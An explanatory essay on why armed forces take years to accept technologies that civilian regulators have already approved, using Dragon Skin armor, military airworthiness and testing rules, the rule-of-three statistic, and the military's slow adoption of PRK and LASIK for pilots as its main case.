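# Why militaries take years to accept technologies that civilian regulators have already approved

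## What a civilian approval covers and what a military still has to decide

Armed forces use many of the same drugs, surgical procedures, aircraft, navigation receivers and software as civilians. A civil regulator has often examined these already, but armed forces usually run a further examination before letting their own people use them on duty, and that can take years. The regulator and the armed force are answering different questions and have different legal duties.

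Body armor is a small example. In the mid-2000s any American could buy Dragon Skin, a vest of overlapping ceramic discs from Pinnacle Armor. Until 2007 it was on the list of bullet-resistant models that meet the requirements of the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Justice Department. But soldiers could not wear it. An Army safety message of March 17, 2006 told commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan to make sure their troops wore only armor that the Army had tested and approved, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The message mentioned Dragon Skin by name and gave commanders 30 days to inspect.

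The Army later released its test results, partly to stop soldiers' families from spending money on Dragon Skin vests. CBS News reported that armor-piercing rounds shattered or went through the discs in 13 of 48 shots. The adhesive that held the discs also weakened when testers took the vest from 20 degrees below zero to 120 above. An earlier NBC report described independent ballistic tests in which Dragon Skin did better than the Army's Interceptor armor. Both results could be right, since a vest can stop more bullets on a test stand and still fail after a day in a hot vehicle. Stars and Stripes' *Justice Department drops Dragon Skin body armor recommendation* recorded both sides of the dispute and noted that all four services had banned the vest for general combat use.

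The Justice Department then withdrew its own listing on much narrower grounds. The NIJ found too little evidence that the vest would keep its ballistic performance over its six-year warranty. Pinnacle replied, according to Police Magazine, that the issue was warranty documents and that no Dragon Skin vest had ever failed on duty. *Dragon Skin* (2015), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, recounts how the quarrel also changed the Army's testing of the armor it did issue. NIJ-certified laboratories had done most of that testing until February 2009, when a senior Army official moved all the acceptance tests to the Army's own test command.

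### What a civil regulator approves

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug or medical device for a stated use. For example, semaglutide's maker sells it as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss, and each brand has its own FDA approval. Health.mil, the website of the US military health system, lists tirzepatide and liraglutide as also having separate brands for the two uses. The FDA judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks for patients with the condition, without considering their jobs.

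Even in civilian life, a prescription does not settle whether someone may take a drug and fly, because other civil authorities consider that separately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets civil pilots take semaglutide for weight loss, but its guidance calls for two weeks of observation after the first dose and 72 hours after each change of dose. The FAA prohibits phentermine, an older weight-loss drug that doctors prescribe widely.

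The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. For a piece of equipment, it writes a Technical Standard Order (TSO), which sets a minimum performance standard, and authorizes companies to manufacture to that standard. The FAA warns in *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* that this authorization is "not an approval to install and use the article in the aircraft"; installation requires separate approval. A navigation receiver with a TSO authorization has therefore met a minimum standard that the FAA set with civil flying in mind, but a buyer still has to find out how it behaves in a particular cockpit.

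### Why civil approval does not bind an armed force

The separation between civilian and military approval is clearest in aviation. An American military aircraft has a military registration, and the FAA cannot issue an airworthiness certificate for it. In *Type Certification Procedures For Military Commercial Derivative Aircraft* (2015), an order about civil designs that the armed services buy and modify, the agency says it has no jurisdiction over the maintenance of these aircraft and only a little over their operation.

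When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a certified design, it issues an airworthiness directive that owners must follow, but the directive applies only to aircraft on the US civil register. The military services generally follow directives as a matter of policy, but they may decide otherwise after weighing the safety impact against mission priorities. If a service prefers a different repair, it can ask for the FAA's opinion. The FAA will concur or not concur, but it will not "grant approval", because the directive never applied to the military aircraft.

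A civilian approval gives a military evidence, often very good evidence, and the U.S. services pay for it. Under a 2012 agreement, they reimburse the FAA for a dedicated Military Certification Office. But the civilian regulator cannot authorize military use, so someone in the military or a civilian official in the defense ministry still has to decide. Medicine is a partial exception because the FDA's rules on unapproved products also apply to military doctors. If the U.S. military wants to use a drug before it is approved, it needs either the FDA's agreement or a special legal route around it.

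### Who decides on the military side

Military acceptance is an armed force's decision that its own people may use a product on duty, with or without limits. Four kinds of decision matter in the cases ahead.

The services set medical standards for their people. A military doctor checks a recruit or pilot against a list of disqualifying conditions, which can include past operations and current medicines. Someone who fails may ask the service's waiver authority for a waiver, which is case-by-case permission to depart from the standard. That official must consider more than the patient's doctor did, because a pilot whose vision fails in flight endangers the crew and anyone depending on the mission.

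For aircraft, each US service has an airworthiness authority, the body that decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA's standards are federal regulations, while a military authority tailors its requirements to each model and its mission. It can accept higher risks because the mission may include combat, an approach the FAA calls unacceptable in civil type certification. It can also demand more than the FAA does, for example on crashworthiness or on surviving enemy fire. When a civil aircraft is modified for military use, a single form records the transfer of responsibility. The manufacturer or modifier lists every deviation from the civil design, and an FAA inspector or an authorized deputy signs for the inspection findings. A military representative then signs to acknowledge the deviations and accept responsibility for deciding whether the aircraft is airworthy. How much the service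 can still rely on the civil certificate depends on how much it has changed, which the US Air Force judges by comparing configuration, usage and environment.

Weapons and other major systems also face an operational test. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines this as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether typical military users could fight with the item. Computer modeling or simulation alone does not count, and the manufacturer's employees may not take part except in roles they would also fill in combat. The President appoints a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from civilian life, and the director's staff are independent of the officials who buy the weapons. Testing of a major program cannot begin until the director has approved the plan in writing. The director then reports on whether the test was adequate and whether the items are "effective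 and suitable for combat".

Under this rule, a major weapon may not go beyond low-rate initial production until the director's report has reached the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) may put the weapon into use earlier, in which case the director has to report as soon as practicable. The rule covers only major programs, so a commercial tablet or a software subscription will normally fall outside it.

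The director's office has also shrunk, losing nearly 100 civilian posts after a May 2025 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The director's office had 173 programs on its oversight list in 2025, and remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They saw a growing risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

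Coverage is thinnest among the programs the Pentagon is trying to field fastest. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programs on the "middle tier" path, a streamlined route to fielding. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that two members of Congress demanded an explanation in August after the office took all its public reports off its website. These changes did not repeal the statute, but they mean that new systems in 2026 get less independent testing than the legal requirement suggests, and that outsiders will have a harder time learning the results.

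Software on a government network needs an authority to operate, which is a named official's written acceptance of the security risk of running it. An official can accept the risk that an intruder will get in through a program without judging whether its answers are right. Daniel Lugo and James Davis of Purdue University found a similar gap in the Pentagon's wider rules for buying software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), they traced an imaginary AI program through the planning documents that a real one would have to produce. The core instructions covered general cybersecurity consistently, but gave weak guidance or none on training data, when to retrain a model, and what to do if its performance drifts. Supplementary documents filled some of these gaps, but a program office has to find them.

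| Decision | Who signs | What the signature covers | Who bears the harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | The agency | A drug or device for a stated use | Patients |
| FAA type certificate or TSO authorization | The agency | A design, or equipment built to a minimum standard | Civil crews, passengers and people on the ground |
| Medical waiver | The service's waiver authority | One person's fitness for a duty | That person, the crew and the unit |
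| Military airworthiness approval | The service's airworthiness authority | An aircraft in its military form, for its mission | Military crews and the troops aboard |
| Full-rate production of a major weapon | A senior acquisition official, after the test director's report | Manufacture in quantity | Troops who fight with the weapon |
| Authority to operate | A named authorizing official | The security risk of software on a network | Anyone who relies on the network or its data |

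A patient can refuse a drug and a passenger can take the train instead of flying, but a soldier under orders mostly has to use the equipment provided. Since the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States*, American service members have also generally been unable to sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. The official who approves a technology for military use is therefore accepting a risk for people who cannot refuse it and have little recourse afterwards. That is a decent reason for the military to review something a civil regulator has already approved. Whether it justifies a delay of five or fifteen years depends on what the second review can find.

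### How to count the lag

Lag here means the number of years from civilian approval to the first general military permission. A standing policy counts as general permission even if it has limits or each applicant still needs a waiver, but a trial does not, however many people enroll.

This definition of lag fits some products badly. US law does not require a regulator to approve a large language model before civilians use it, so for American models the sensible starting point is public release. The lag is negative when an armed force wants a product before the regulator has approved it. It is undefined for Dragon Skin, which the Army never accepted, and an average over accepted products leaves out all such rejections. The lag also combines years of testing, years of waiting for somebody to start testing, and years in which nobody had asked for the product.

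### What a clean record proves

If an armed force runs n trials of its own and sees no failures, it can use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/n.

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that chance is one in twenty, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

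If a procedure has no failures in 300 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. (A procedure that fails 1% of the time would give 300 clean results in a row about 4.9% of the time.) This upper bound falls to 0.1% after 3,000 clean cases and to one in a million after three million. The Army officer who presented the Dragon Skin results told reporters that "Zero failures is the correct answer". Even if the vest had stopped all 48 shots, the data would still have been compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

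*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* introduced the rule to surgeons in 1995, crediting a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, and cautioned them against treating zero complications as proof of safety. Drug-safety specialists also use the rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the opposite problem they have encountered. When no trial subject has suffered an event, 3/n can be far higher than the event's true frequency. The bound is the highest risk the data cannot rule out, not an estimate of the risk, so an official who reads "up to 1%" as "probably about 1%" will reject many safe products.

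Sample size also limits what a military trial can add. If a million civilians have had an operation and very few have come to harm, the service will learn almost nothing new about the ordinary risk from another 300 military patients. The trial is worth running only if military use differs in some way from civilian use.

### Hazards that civilian use does not contain

Civilian data often leave out conditions that a military will face. The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions of use, but civilian experience, however large, contains no ejections from fighter aircraft. A modest military trial probably wouldn't contain any either. Suppose that one sortie in 50,000 ends in an ejection, an invented but plausible figure. Then 300 sorties will contain, on average, 0.006 ejections. A defect that injured the pilot in every ejection would raise the injury rate per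 sortie by only 0.002%, far too little for a trial of that size to detect. So testers have to produce the hazard on purpose, with a sled, a centrifuge or a blast of air, and count failures under those conditions alone.

Jamming also breaks the assumption that receivers fail independently. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver uses, and every receiver within range can lose the signal at the same moment. If ten thousand receivers have each worked for a year, that is excellent evidence about how often components fail, but hardly any evidence about how likely all the receivers are to lose the signal at once.

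An enemy makes failures harder to predict because it can choose where to attack. Engineers can estimate the rate of metal fatigue from past flights, but an opponent looks for the weakest part of the aircraft, and has more reason to do so as an armed force comes to depend more on the product. There may be no fixed probability of failure to put a bound on. Testers can instead attack the product themselves and see what happens.

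Congress has required live-fire testing of major combat systems since 1986. Testers must fire munitions that the system is likely to meet in combat at the system itself, loaded with the fuel and other dangerous materials it would normally carry. They must give first priority to casualties among the users, and test early enough for designers to correct problems before production grows. Civil regulators have no reason to do this, and the FAA generally will not certify guns, missiles or jamming equipment. But the Secretary of Defense can waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and explaining how the Pentagon will judge survivability instead. The President can also suspend them during war or mobilization.

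## Laser eye surgery for military pilots

In 1977 Steven Schallhorn and a college friend applied to fly for the U.S. Navy, which then required its pilots to read every letter on the 20/20 line of an eye chart without glasses. Schallhorn passed and later taught at Topgun, the Navy's fighter weapons school. His friend was slightly nearsighted in one eye and could not become a pilot. Schallhorn then trained as an eye surgeon and ran the Navy's first trials of laser surgery. Hillman (2016) reports that the friend had the operation more than 25 years after he applied.

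Laser surgery for nearsightedness became available to American civilians in 1995. Military pilots waited about five more years for one form of it and nine or more for another. In the meantime, the services tested it under conditions that few civilian patients face, such as thin air, night landings on an aircraft carrier and the wind blast of an ejection.

### Myopia and four operations

A nearsighted, or myopic, eye focuses light from distant objects in front of the retina because the eyeball is too long or the cornea (the clear front surface) curves too steeply. Eye doctors measure the error in diopters (D). A person with one diopter of myopia has unaided vision of 20/40 to 20/60, meaning they must stand 20 feet from a letter that a normal eye can read from 40 to 60 feet. The cornea does two-thirds of the eye's focusing, so a surgeon can treat myopia by flattening its center.

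Radial keratotomy (RK) was the first refractive surgery to become common in the United States. The surgeon uses a blade to make spoke-like cuts around the outer part of the cornea. The cuts weaken that part, so the pressure inside the eye pushes it outward and the center flattens. *New Refractive Surgery Procedures and Their Implications for Aviation Safety*, an FAA review (Nakagawara, Wood and Montgomery, 2006), reports that more than a million Americans have had RK since the late 1970s. Surgeons now rarely perform it.

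Photorefractive keratectomy (PRK) uses an excimer laser, which vaporizes tiny amounts of tissue with little effect on the surrounding tissue. The surgeon removes the cornea's thin outer layer, and the laser reshapes the tissue beneath. The outer layer grows back within days, but the healing is painful, and vision can take weeks or months to settle.

In LASIK (laser in situ keratomileusis), the surgeon cuts a hinged flap in the cornea, 0.1 to 0.2 millimeters thick, folds it aside, treats the tissue underneath with the same kind of laser and puts the flap back. Many patients see well almost at once, but an injury might later shift the flap. SMILE (small incision lenticule extraction) avoids the flap. A laser cuts a thin, lens-shaped piece of tissue inside the cornea, and the surgeon removes it through a small slit.

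### The dates

The FDA approved PRK on October 20, 1995, for one company's laser and for eyes with 1.5 to 7 diopters of myopia. An Air Force article, Schilter-Lowe's *LASIK, PRK waivers not required*, gives the month as December, but the October date appears in the FDA's list of approved lasers and in Healio's *FDA grants milestone excimer laser approval for PRK* (1995), a trade report published less than two weeks after the approval. The FDA's list also has entries from March and September 1995, which are probably for removing corneal scars, the excimer laser's first approved use on the eye.

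The starting date for LASIK is less clear because surgeons were already performing it with an approved laser and an approved cutting tool, and at first saw no need for separate approval to use the two together. The FDA's list gives July 30, 1998, as the first approval, a year later than the date in Nakagawara and colleagues' review. That approval covered only a single machine, which the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record identifies by serial number. The next LASIK approval came in October 1999. The FDA first approved a SMILE laser on September 13, 2016.

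The FAA moved earlier than the FDA. From the early 1980s it certified civil pilots who had had radial keratotomy, and by the mid-1990s it had one rule for all refractive surgery (surgery to correct the eye's focus). A pilot who met the ordinary vision standard needed no waiver if an eye specialist confirmed that the eye had healed, that vision was stable and that glare was not a significant problem. According to *Eye care options*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, in December 1997 the FAA accepted the surgery for every class of medical certificate, while no branch of the armed forces would take a flight-training applicant who had had it. Most airlines were also stricter than the FAA and were reluctant to hire pilots who had had the surgery.

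In the table, the last three columns give the first general permission for aviators.

| Operation | FDA approval | FAA accepts civil pilots | First military study | Air Force | Navy | Army |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RK | Not on the FDA's laser lists | Early 1980s | By 1996 | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| PRK | October 20, 1995 | By 1996 | 1993 | 2000 | After July 2000, by 2008 | After July 2000, by 2016 |
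| LASIK | July 30, 1998 | By 1996 | By 2003 | 2007 | After March 2010, by 2016 | After July 2000, by 2016 |

The Air Force accepted PRK about five years after the FDA approved it, and LASIK about nine years after. The Navy took at least eleven years to accept LASIK, even though it had begun its first PRK study in 1993, two years before the FDA approved PRK. That study of 30 patients was promising, but no naval aviator on active duty had PRK until 2000, so the longest part of the wait came between the small study and the first trial in aviators.

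### What the civil record could show

Civil pilots had been flying after eye surgery for more than a decade, so a working group from the three armed services asked the FAA's medical institute to study them. Nakagawara, Wood and Montgomery (1999), in *Refractive Surgery in the Civil Airman Population by Class of Medical Certificate*, found 3,761 airmen with some form of refractive surgery in the FAA's medical records for 1994–96, about 6 in every 1,000. At least 125 of them were employed as pilots, mostly by airlines.

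They then searched the accident, incident and near-collision databases from 1980 to 1996 and found no case that listed refractive surgery as a cause or contributing factor. They warned that this result "could be misleading", because accident investigators rarely checked whether a pilot had been able to see properly.

The same researchers later tried a method that did not depend on investigators. In *The Aviation Accident Experience of Civilian Airmen With Refractive Surgery* (2002), Nakagawara, Montgomery and Wood matched medical records to accident records. Pilots with refractive surgery had 3.86 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 2.62 for other pilots. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), but the surgery group had only 31 accidents. Based on the variances they published, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about one fewer accident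 per 100,000 hours to about 3.5 more, so the surgery could have made no difference or more than doubled the accident rate.

Investigators reported some trouble seeing in three of the 31 accidents. One pilot taxied into a baggage cart on a dark ramp, another was in a midair collision in which neither pilot avoided the other, and a third landed in a pool of water six to eight inches deep that he had mistaken for wet sand. Nobody could tie any of these accidents to the surgery with certainty. About three-quarters of the surgery group had had radial keratotomy (RK), which is done with a blade and which the services had no intention of accepting, so they could learn little about laser surgery from the figures.

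### Radial keratotomy and thin air

The Navy had its own reasons to distrust RK. A Navy SEAL who had had RK took a blow to the eye, and the eyeball ruptured. Frank Butler, the Navy doctor who had to judge whether the man could dive again, recommended that the Navy keep disqualifying divers who had had RK, make an exception for this SEAL because he was so valuable, and start research on PRK, which was still experimental. Hillman adds that the SEAL went back to diving and had no other complications from the RK.

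Vision can also keep changing for years after radial keratotomy (RK). In a trial that began in 1982, ten surgeons performed the same eight-cut operation on 757 eyes. After five years, 13% of the eyes had shifted toward farsightedness by a diopter or more, and after ten years 43% had, according to a 2006 review by Nakagawara and colleagues.

The most serious finding for aviation was that altitude could change the vision of people who had had radial keratotomy (RK). Tisdale, Evangelista and colleagues, in *The Effect of Altitude on Vision in Military Personnel*, trace the evidence to a 1988 case report. In 1995 doctors described RK patients in Bolivia, at 12,000 feet, whose corneas flattened and whose sight shifted progressively toward farsightedness. A 1996 study on Pikes Peak, co-written by Schallhorn, found significant and worsening changes after 24 hours at 14,100 feet. That year a physician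 who had had RK in both eyes suffered disabling changes at 27,000 feet on Everest. In 1998 an experiment with airtight goggles traced the shift to a lack of oxygen at the eye.

The hazard was real, but unsurprisingly it had not appeared in the civil accident record. Private pilots mostly fly low and for short periods, and airline crews sit in pressurized cabins. A military pilot may have to live at a mountain base or fly with the cabin open. An oxygen mask over the nose and mouth does not protect the cornea, which takes most of its oxygen directly from the air. A pilot who passed an eye test at sea level could see badly after a day in the mountains.

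The newer operations have done better. Studies of PRK at altitude, including one by the Air Force, found no significant change in the cornea. The evidence for LASIK is mixed. One patient became noticeably nearsighted while mountain climbing in Peru, two physicians lost some distance vision at 22,841 feet in Argentina, and a goggle experiment in 2001 also produced a shift toward nearsightedness. Other climbers with LASIK, including one on Everest, saw normally.

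Tisdale and colleagues tested SMILE by putting 17 active-duty volunteers in an altitude chamber and taking them in steps to a simulated 22,500 feet, with 10 to 30 minutes at each level. The volunteers breathed pure oxygen through aircrew masks throughout. The team reported no significant change in sharpness of vision, focus, or the shape or thickness of the cornea.

The study is decent evidence that SMILE patients can see normally on a short flight, but it didn't test longer stays at altitude, such as a month at a mountain airfield. The whole test took about an hour, whereas the RK patients on Pikes Peak had a day for their eyes to change. Five of the six reported p-values fell between 0.058 and 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and a study of 17 people can easily miss a modest effect. The maker of the SMILE laser also paid for the study.

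### From 30 patients to 785 aviators

In the Navy's first study of photorefractive keratectomy (PRK), Schallhorn and colleagues treated 30 sailors and Marines with between 2 and 5.5 diopters of myopia (Schallhorn, Blanton et al., 1996, *Preliminary results of photorefractive keratectomy in active-duty United States Navy personnel*). A year later, all 30 had 20/20 vision or better without glasses, whereas civilian studies often counted 20/40 as a success.

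But the researchers also measured how much light scattered inside the eye and how well patients could see faint contrasts in glare. Both were worse a month after surgery and returned to normal within 3 months, or 12 months when the pupils were wide open. One patient's night vision deteriorated so much that he or she refused treatment on the other eye, and the light scatter in the treated eye was still abnormal. The eye chart alone would not have revealed this problem. One case in 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 17%, and a service that lands aircraft on ships at night had good reason to study more people given that risk and uncertainty.

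The Navy then bought a laser and studied visual recovery, extreme environments and marksmanship, according to EyeWorld (2016), a magazine for eye surgeons. Special forces were allowed to have the surgery before pilots were. Schallhorn recalls that an admiral accepted the risk for the SEALs because he thought the surgery would save lives and improve performance.

*Some Active Duty Troops Cleared for Laser Eye Surgery* (Rhem, 2000) describes how the rules differed by service and job in July 2000. Most troops could have PRK or LASIK, but SEALs and Navy divers could have only PRK. The Army was giving free PRK to soldiers at Fort Bragg, with priority for Special Forces and Rangers, but its aviators would fail their flight physicals after either operation. The Air Force barred all its aviators from both operations, though its officials expected to approve PRK waivers soon. The Navy grounded aviators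 who had either operation, unless they were enrolled in one of two studies.

The Retention study covered aviators who had lost their flight status because their eyesight had deteriorated too far. Tanzer (2008), in *Laser Vision Correction in the US Military*, reports that 785 of them had PRK. After six months, 94% could see 20/20 or better without glasses, and all 785 had returned to full flight status. By then they had flown more than 48,000 hours and made over 19,500 landings, including 2,622 arrested landings on carriers. (EyeWorld, quoting a Navy review, gives 47,051 hours and 2,979 carrier landings.) About 90% could fly without glasses or contact lenses within six weeks. In addition, 87% reported that they saw better during carrier landings, though having just regained their careers may have made their answers more favorable.

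The trial's flight hours average about 61 per aviator. Even if none of them had ended in an accident, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the accident rate at about 6 per 100,000 hours, more than double the civil rate for pilots without surgery. The trial therefore could not show that PRK was as safe as having natural 20/20 vision, but it did show that pilots with PRK had performed the hardest visual task in naval aviation thousands of times and that all of them had met the standard for flying again. The Navy approved PRK for its aviators based on these results.

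The Army did not gather this kind of evidence on its own pilots, at least at first. DecenTrialz's *Initial Evaluation of Photorefractive Keratectomy in U.S. Army Personnel* describes a trial that began in August 2001 and excluded anyone who was on flight status or likely to be within ten years.

### Trained aviators and applicants

The Navy ran a separate study for people who wanted to become pilots. The difference between applicants and trained aviators matters for any technology that changes who is fit for a job. When a trained aviator's eyesight fails, the service must either accept a small unknown risk or lose someone on whom it has already spent years and a great deal of money. If the service turns away an applicant, it can usually find another with good natural eyesight, and the loss falls mostly on the applicant. An official who accepts a bad applicant may get the blame, while nobody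 will notice the good ones who went elsewhere. Butler's advice on the injured SEAL followed the same reasoning, since RK would keep other divers out but this one was too valuable to lose.

The service knows more about trained pilots than about applicants. It knows how well the pilots flew before surgery, and their experience may make up for slightly worse vision. An applicant has no flying record, and may be starting a career of twenty years or more after an operation whose results the services had followed for only a few years.

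This last worry was legitimate. *Long-Term Outcomes of Refractive Surgery Performed During the Military* (2019) is a follow-up of 80 veterans, most of them treated with PRK. A few months after surgery, 82% could see 20/20 or better without glasses, but after about eight years only 49% could. The average eye had become a little over half a diopter more nearsighted, which the researchers suspected was due to other changes in the eye rather than the surgery itself. A pilot can correct that shift with glasses, but a six-month trial in experienced aviators could not have detected it.

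The Navy's Accessions study admitted more than 300 applicants to flight training after PRK and compared them with more than 5,000 other students. EyeWorld quotes the Navy's conclusion that in no case did the PRK students do worse than the comparison group. The study was better designed than the Retention study because it had a comparison group and its students were learning to fly with their corrected eyes. Stanley and colleagues reported in *Laser refractive surgery in the United States Navy* (2008) that students who had had PRK could by then enter naval flight training.

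Schallhorn told EyeWorld that nearsightedness had accounted for 70% of the people who could not become Navy pilots. Joseph Pasternak, who now directs the refractive surgery center at Walter Reed military hospital, missed the vision standard by a letter or two in one eye in the early 1980s. He told the Defense Health Agency that he could have been a navigator but not a pilot.

The lag harmed only some of these people, because there was no good operation to approve until the 1990s. Those it harmed were applicants in the late 1990s and early 2000s, who could have had PRK from any civilian surgeon but would have lost their chance to fly by doing so. Their number is hard to estimate. Schilter-Lowe reports that about 500 applicants per year later went through the Air Force's waiver process for laser surgery, so 500 is a plausible upper limit on the number of applicants the Air Force lost in each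 year of delay. The true figure was probably much lower, since far fewer people had had the surgery in the 1990s.

Charles Reilly, a former chief of Air Force ophthalmology, told Hillman in an interview that by 2016 a quarter of the people entering Air Force pilot training had had refractive surgery, and that they graduated at a higher rate than the rest. This suggests that the old rule had been excluding strong candidates. It does not show that surgery makes better pilots, because people who pay for an operation, or arrange one, in order to fly are probably more determined than average.

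### The LASIK flap

The services objected to LASIK in particular because surgeons feared that an ejection could tear off the flap that the procedure cuts in the cornea. When a pilot ejects, the seat accelerates sharply upward and the pilot's face then hits the air at the speed of the aircraft. Losing the flap could leave the pilot with bad vision when landing in the sea or behind enemy lines.

Too few civilian patients or pilots in a trial would eject from aircraft to show whether the corneal flap cut in LASIK stays in place, so researchers used animals. For *Laser in situ keratomileusis flap stability during simulated aircraft ejection* (2003), Goodman, Johnson and colleagues cut flaps in 36 eyes of 25 rabbits and let them heal for a month. They then sedated the rabbits, strapped them into an ejection-seat simulator that the Air Force used to train pilots, and fired it at nine times the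 force of gravity. No flap moved, and the focus of the eyes changed by an average of 0.04 diopters.

This test found no failures in 36 eyes, which could still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 8%, or more if a rabbit's two eyes tend to fail together. The researchers also had not used the laser to remove any tissue, and the seat simulator reproduced the upward jolt of an ejection but not the wind. Another group, which included Navy researchers, tested the wind. Tanzer, who worked on that study, reports that flaps in an animal model stayed in place under forces equal to an ejection at 400 knots and came off only at about 700 knots, a speed at which a person would not survive ejecting.

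This was the more informative test because it increased the force until the flap failed, showing the margin of safety as well as whether the flap could withstand a given force. The flap failed only at forces greater than a pilot could survive, so the danger that had kept LASIK out of cockpits turned out not to matter.

More ordinary injuries can still dislodge the flap. Nakagawara and colleagues' 2006 review cites reports of this happening between six weeks and 38 months after surgery. That risk may be a stronger reason for an infantryman or a boxer to avoid LASIK than ejection was for a pilot. In 2010 the Army still preferred surface operations such as PRK for soldiers going into combat.

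The Air Force accepted LASIK for aviation personnel in 2007, with a waiver, but seems to have kept some limits at first. The U.S. Air Force's *Refractive surgery program policy changes* announced that, from May 21 (apparently of the same year), people who had had LASIK could also apply for aviation jobs, and that the service was lifting its restrictions on altitude and high-performance aircraft. It cited the studies of wind blast and altitude as the reason. Ophthalmology Times' *U.S. Air Force study* (2008) reported that Air Force aviators' ability to see faint contrasts returned much faster after LASIK than after PRK.

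The Navy took longer, partly because it wanted to choose the best version of the operation. Tanzer and Schallhorn assigned 480 service members who were not aviators to four different lasers and found no significant difference between them. In a study of 300 people, they compared three tools for cutting the flap. All three were safe, but patients recovered faster and saw better when the surgeon used a femtosecond laser, which fires extremely short pulses. Tanzer and Schallhorn also tested 21 nearsighted people in a night-driving simulator before and after LASIK. With glare, 41% identified a target better after surgery and 3% did worse.

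By April 2007, the Navy was willing to let certain aviators have LASIK if a femtosecond laser cut the flap and a detailed map of each eye's optical errors guided the correction, according to Healio's *Latest technology allowing laser vision correction in naval aviators* (2007). This was a trial, and in March 2010 it was still the only way for a naval aviator to have LASIK and keep flying, according to Healio's *US military the vanguard in refractive surgery research and implementation* (2010).

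The Navy's motive was to get pilots flying again sooner. After PRK, a naval aviator had to wait at least three months to fly. Pilots have to fly regularly to keep their qualifications, and Tanzer told Healio (2009) that each day out of the cockpit put those qualifications at risk and that making up the lost time cost money.

The trial enrolled 330 people, of whom 100 were pilots and 230 were other aircrew, according to the American Refractive Surgery Council's *U.S. Military Tests Out Wavefront-Guided Laser Vision Correction*. Elizabeth Hofmeister, one of the investigators, reports that 98.3% of eyes with nearsightedness or mixed astigmatism (an unevenly curved cornea) and 95.7% of farsighted eyes reached 20/20 or better without glasses. Vision was stable after two weeks in nearsighted patients and after four in farsighted patients, and the Navy now lets them fly again after those intervals.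 In anonymous questionnaires, 96% said LASIK had made them more effective aviators.

Two nearsighted eyes out of 558 (0.4%) lost two lines on the eye chart even with the best possible glasses, and the true rate could be as high as about 1.1%. For any complication that did not occur in the trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.9% per aviator, or 3% counting only the 100 pilots. Neither an airline nor the Navy would accept a 3% chance that a pilot's eyesight would fail.

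The Navy did not have to rely on the 330 for that, though. American surgeons had performed 5.1 million LASIK operations by 2001, and by 2007 the armed forces had done more than 224,000 refractive operations of all types, on 112,000 patients. Tanzer knew of one military patient who had to leave the service because of complications, or 0.0009% (his article gives 0.009%). That patient could read the 20/20 line but complained of poor vision quality, much like the patient in the 1993 study who refused a second operation.

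The trial in aviators was useful mainly for finding out how quickly people could return to flying and whether they could see well enough to fly, which civilian data could not establish. The evidence on ejection came from a few dozen animals, at a small fraction of the trial's time and cost. The main ejection tests were complete by 2006, a year before the Air Force accepted LASIK and at least four years before the Navy did.

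### Current practice and implantable lenses

The Air Force has since dropped the waivers. Schilter-Lowe's article, from 2014 or later, reports that aircrew and applicants no longer need a waiver for PRK or LASIK once their vision has stabilized, and no longer need to renew one every three years. Steve Wright of the Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine said that waivers had made a difference in too few cases to justify the paperwork. About 300 aircrew and 500 applicants had gone through the process each year. The change lets some aircrew return to flight days or weeks earlier.

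In February 2026 the Defense Health Agency reported that Pasternak's center at Walter Reed had performed about 1,850 laser procedures in 2025. Students at the U.S. Naval Academy made up about 45% of the patients, and many of them needed the surgery to qualify for the careers they wanted. Doctors had recommended PRK to one midshipman who hoped to fly for the Marines. The center offers both PRK and LASIK, and tends to use LASIK for larger corrections. Patients still need their command's approval.

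Pasternak estimates that significant problems from the surgery affect about one eye in a thousand and are usually treatable. He compares this with the risk of contact lenses, which are often the alternative. Troops are not supposed to wear contacts when deployed, but many do, and he has seen as many people sidelined by infections from them as by combat injuries to the eye. A fair assessment of slow approval has to include the risks of what people use while they wait.

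Other countries' forces have followed a similar path. Hofmeister, quoted by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, lists military refractive surgery programs in Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Israel, Japan and Singapore, although the French defense ministry does not pay for the surgery.

The next candidate, already in civilian use, is an artificial lens that a surgeon places inside the eye, in front of the natural one. It can help people who have too much myopia, or too thin a cornea, for a laser to correct safely. The FDA approved the first such lens for myopia in 2004. A 2006 review by Nakagawara and colleagues listed these lenses among the new technologies that the aviation community would have to consider. Walter Reed's account of its laser center does not include them.

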